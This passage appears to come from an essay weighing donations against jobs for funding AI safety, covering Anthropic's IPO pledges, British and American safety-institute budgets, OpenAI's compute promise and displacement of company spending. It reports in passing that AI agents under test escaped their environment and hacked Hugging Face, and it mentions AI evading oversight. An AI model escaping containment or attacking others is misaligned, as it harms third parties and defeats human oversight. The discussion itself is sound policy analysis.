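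Money without such ties may soon be a much smaller share of the total. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is 20 times Manifund's figure for all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026, though much of it will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

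The new money will arrive gradually. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), but many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. *‘Voluntary, revocable’* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price.

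Until then, new projects have fewer sources of funding. Large funders often take three to six months to decide, while someone who already knows a project's founders could send $20,000 within a week. If the project does well, it will have results to show when the larger donors arrive. This is a reason for people who already plan to donate to give sooner, but not for people to leave well-paid jobs hoping the new donors will fund their work. Some people did that when FTX's money became available in 2022, and it was gone within months.

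Anthropic matches some employee donations at up to three to one, Canelakes reports, but company matching schemes generally exclude 501(c)(4) groups. In the tax example above, a full match would turn an Anthropic employee's $1 million gift to charity into $4 million. Lobbying would then have to do about six times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, ignoring the different tax treatment of shares.

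### Donations that change public budgets

A gift to an advocacy group is an attempt to influence public budgets and rules from outside government, and it can have effects the donor did not expect. Leicht discusses one example, a draft law called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed to strengthen and fund CAISI, the federal testing unit, and to turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into national law. In exchange, the draft would have overridden many other state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed this trade and ran advertisements against Trahan. Someone who had donated to the group hoping for larger government budgets for AI safety would have helped it fight a bill that offered such funding. Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway, and believes the group expects a better deal later.

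The break-even test for jobs also works for such gifts. Suppose the donor in the tax example gives $658,750 to a group lobbying for an extra $100 million in government funding for AI testing, and each public dollar does half as much good as a dollar given to a research charity. To match the $1 million charitable gift, the donation has to raise the chance of success by two percentage points. That is plausible for a small group with good access to the right committee, but nobody could confirm it afterwards.

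Philanthropists can also encourage a government to run a programme by offering part of the money. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on making AI systems safe under a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) planned $20 million of grants over two years, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy and the rest from public funds. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects.

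If NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on research unrelated to safety, Open Philanthropy redirected three public dollars to safety for each dollar it gave. Counting only the benefit to safety, the partnership was then better than an ordinary Open Philanthropy grant if each dollar the programme spent did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar of that grant. If NSF would have funded some of the same research anyway, the partnership achieved less.

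Open Philanthropy gave up control over the grants in return for the public money. NSF made all the decisions, while its partners could only observe the process and read the reviews. Several of the winning projects concerned robots, self-driving cars or power grids, which a donor worried about far more capable AI might value less than Open Philanthropy's usual grants. Few private donors could offer an agency $5 million, but a grantmaker can arrange such a deal and officials can shape its results. NSF listed four programme directors for the whole $20 million.

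### When a donation can cost a government job

Donating to one party's candidates may hurt a person's chances of a job in the other party's administration, because anyone can look up those contributions. The risk is greatest for political appointments, where even a spouse's donations can count against an applicant. Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups are usually not public. With a Republican president in office until January 2029, donations to Democrats are the greater risk for someone who wants a federal post soon.

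But if everyone who understood AI safety avoided political donations for this reason, candidates who support it would have less money to answer industry-funded attacks. People with no realistic prospect of a government job lose little by giving, so they are the obvious donors. Those who want such a job are usually better off not giving, or giving to only one party if they would only work for that party anyway. Giving a few hundred dollars is a particularly poor choice for someone who is undecided, because it barely helps the candidate and still appears in the public record.

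## What happened to government and company safety budgets

The case for influencing budgets assumes that somebody can get money allocated to AI safety and that it will stay allocated. Britain, the United States and OpenAI all made promises in 2023, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept them.

### Britain: from a taskforce to AISI

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI and make it safe. Two months later the government chose a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about the race to build superhuman AI. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

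The government had already announced the £100 million before Hogarth became chair, so he did not secure it, but he probably had more effect on how it was spent. If he moved 10 per cent of it from promoting AI to testing AI, he redirected £10 million, which is more than a century of Jeff Kaufman's donations. The 10 per cent is an invented figure, and no public record shows what another chair would have done.

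The institute survived a change of government in 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which DSIT (2025) called a "reset". Research on keeping AI under human control continued. The institute's first grant fund, described in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000 per project for work including the oversight and control of AI systems.

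Until October 2026, AISI's supporters in government had protected its budget but had not persuaded DSIT to expand it. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT intended this to "maintain current operations", but it meant a cut of about 9 per cent in 2026/27, followed by three years without a rise for inflation. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget from £220 million to £400 million a year.

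### The October 2026 package

The additional £120 million changed that, but by how much depends on the period it covers, which HM Treasury did not give when it announced the sum. Spread over the four years to 2029/30, the money would raise AISI's budget by half, to £90 million a year. Over three years, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. The press report *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gives a three-year period for an AI Economics Institute's funding but none for AISI's.

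Less than a fifth of the UK government's AI security funding package was for AISI. The items listed in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) add up to £621 million.

| Purpose | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| Biological defence | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| Investment in British AI companies, research contracts, chip design, economic research and other items | £206 million | 33% |

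AISI's part is only a fifth of this money, so it would be wrong to describe the total as AI safety funding. The biological money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. This could save many lives in a natural epidemic or one caused by a pathogen made with AI, but it does nothing to make AI systems easier to control. Most of the cyber money similarly pays for using AI to find and fix weaknesses in other software.

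*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the total had risen above £700 million by Budget day, 28 October. The additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. This is closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI, but it funds emergency response, not research into building safer systems. Even with the unit included, less than a quarter of the total goes to the risk that AI systems themselves misbehave, and AISI also spends part of its budget on cyber and biological misuse.

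*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says that the laboratory will be an independent non-profit and that the government wants philanthropists to help pay for it. Private gifts could displace public funding, so anyone considering a large gift should ask for a commitment that public funding will continue.

### Who won the £120 million

Events did much to bring about the British funding. Hürriyet Daily News linked the British plans to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put pressure on governments to act. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged the "extraordinary predictions" that AI companies and their employees had recently made, and promised to take such warnings seriously. He also noted that the prime minister had given him a seat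 at the cabinet table. That day the government also announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions possible legal changes to protect hospitals and utilities against AI that evades human oversight. The Treasury announced the money on 24 October.

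John Healey, the chancellor, made the final decision in his first Budget. Only his role and Narayan's are public, though officials must have prepared the £120 million figure and campaigners may have helped create the demand for it.

Even someone who raised the chance of the £120 million by only one percentage point added £1.2 million in expected funding, equal to about 13 years of Kaufman's donations, or six or seven years if a public pound does half as much good as a donated one. But nobody can tell whether a person raised the chance by one percentage point or not at all, and many people who worked on AI policy that autumn could sincerely believe they had raised it by that much.

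The people who kept AISI going on a flat budget may also deserve some of the credit for the later increase. When ministers wanted to spend more on AI safety, they already had an institute with over a hundred technical experts to fund.

### The United States: three names and $10 million

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024 and the same for 2026.

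In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was not enough and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure.

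Even if this bill became law, the centre would not automatically receive any money. In an authorisation, Congress sets out what an agency may do and usually suggests how much to spend on it. The money comes from separate appropriations laws, which different committees write. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised. For 2024, it had authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about $9.1 billion. At the same rate, an authorisation of $20 million would give the centre about $11.6 million, hardly more than it has now.

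Obernolte is the person most clearly associated with the proposed increase, and so far he has won no additional money. A congressional employee who helped write his bill would have won none either. The work may still prove useful, because a permanent legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and give appropriators a figure to start from. Someone who wants to increase the centre's budget soon would do better to work for the appropriations committees than for the science committee.

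The centre has become less useful to the public, though its budget has not changed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director took over in April and lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the parent institute as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to two former officials who spoke anonymously, the White House recently asked the staff to report to it informally.

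Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible. An unpublished test could do a lot of good if it persuaded the president to act, but researchers, voters and other governments could not use the results. In the break-even test for jobs, the budget B has stayed the same while v, the good done by each dollar, has probably fallen. An employee who had spent years improving the centre's tests could not have prevented this.

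OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. By early November, the centre's budget had not increased, despite this request and the incidents that had alarmed ministers in London. President Trump instead asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement. The centre's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of AISI's budget before its increase. The same incidents were followed by a large budget increase in Britain and no change in the US, which makes it hard to argue that alarming events are enough to change a public budget.

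### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made the best-known company safety pledge in July 2023, when it created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a safety researcher.

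OpenAI's promise covered 20 per cent of the computing power it had in 2023, not of what it would acquire later. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

OpenAI appears to have delivered much less. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. In August 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. That promise is easier to keep because it can include work on existing products that the company would have done anyway. OpenAI has not published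 figures that would let outsiders check.

Sutskever and Leike probably deserve much of the credit for the original promise. Few employees will have as much authority in an AI company as Sutskever had, and he still could not make OpenAI keep the promise. Someone comparing a company job with donating should therefore count only the resources they expect the company to deliver. If a manager wins a promise of $10 million and the company delivers a quarter of it, the manager's leverage is a quarter of what it first seemed. Money that has already paid for staff or equipment is safer than a percentage promised over several years.

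### Proposals for a fixed share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton helped develop modern machine learning.

Reuters puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, which includes many things besides AI research. Assuming research was half of that, a third of the research budget would be $2 billion, slightly more than Manifund's estimate for all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. On the same assumption, an employee who persuaded the company to move one percentage point of its research budget to safety would redirect $60 million a year, nearly 500 times Kaufman's annual gift.

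Numbers like this make company jobs look very attractive, but without published safety budgets no outsider could confirm that the shift had happened. A company could reach a third by relabelling its work on model reliability as safety. Governments are also well short of the target. AISI's £240 million was 12 per cent of the £2 billion for Britain's AI plan, although much of the rest was for computing facilities rather than research.

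Most safety commitments that companies have put a figure on since 2025 have been for work by outsiders. The largest British example is the support OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory. That support doesn't show how much either company spends on making its own models safe.

### Whether outside work replaces company spending

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 argues that companies do roughly as much safety work as their commercial interests require. If so, displacement would cancel much of what donors achieve by paying for the same kind of work. A simple formula shows how much:

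T = S + (1 − d) × E

- S is what a company would spend on safety without outside help.
- E is what outsiders spend on work the company could use instead of its own.
- d is the fraction of E that the company offsets by spending less.
- T is the total that results.

Suppose a company would spend $100 million on safety, donors add a $10 million research grant, and d is 0.8 (all invented figures). The company cuts its own spending by $8 million, so the total rises to only $102 million. A law that made the company spend 5 per cent more would add $5 million, so a $10 million campaign for the law would do as well as the grant if the campaign had a 40 per cent chance of success. If the law covered five similar companies, the campaign would need only an 8 per cent chance.

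The argument relies heavily on the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the post, the incident gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security and made governments and the public more aware of the danger, which increased S in the formula.

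If visible incidents make companies and governments spend more on safety, then work that prevents minor incidents may also prevent that increase in spending. The post suggests that such work could be slightly harmful until AI systems become able to take control from people, after which preventing incidents becomes essential. It recommends funding work that companies are unlikely to do soon, such as policy advocacy, ambitious research on making AI safe, and ways to verify an international treaty.

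OpenAI's broken promise fits the first half of the argument, because the company appears to have returned to spending what it wanted. A simpler explanation is that computing power was scarce and every team wanted more. Britain's decision fits the idea that incidents raise spending, but the American case does not, at least for public money, because CAISI's budget did not change.

The post contains a simplified model but no measurements, so nobody knows whether d is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. It probably varies with the type of work. An outside team that tests a new model for ordinary security flaws may save the company the cost of testing for them itself. A team that discovers an unknown problem may lead the company to spend more, which would make d negative. Outside researchers can also make a safety measure cheap enough for a company to adopt when it would otherwise have done nothing.

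The post's author accepts that some companies may spend more on preventing catastrophe than their commercial interests require. The author also thinks displacement was a minor problem until recently, because companies had little commercial reason to do this work. Past donations to technical research may therefore have achieved more than similar donations would now.

The suggestion about minor incidents deserves much less weight than the point about displacement. Nobody can be sure that an incident will stay minor or that governments will respond well, and nobody knows when AI systems will become capable of taking control. A donor can act on the displacement point alone by choosing work that companies would not otherwise pay for.

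By this argument, employees do more good by enlarging the safety budget, for example by persuading managers to expand the team, than by filling a safety job that someone equally good would have taken. They might also do good by refusing to let the company hide a problem behind a good test score. Similarly, according to the post, it matters whether the people doing this work care about preventing catastrophe or only about meeting the company's targets. The post also describes earning to give as a good reason to work at an AI company, and advises people with high salaries to consider donating.

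If companies published their budgets, outsiders could estimate d by checking whether a company cut its safety spending after donors funded similar work. An employee who persuaded a company to publish its budget, or an official who helped make publication a legal requirement, would make future donations easier to direct, even without moving any money.
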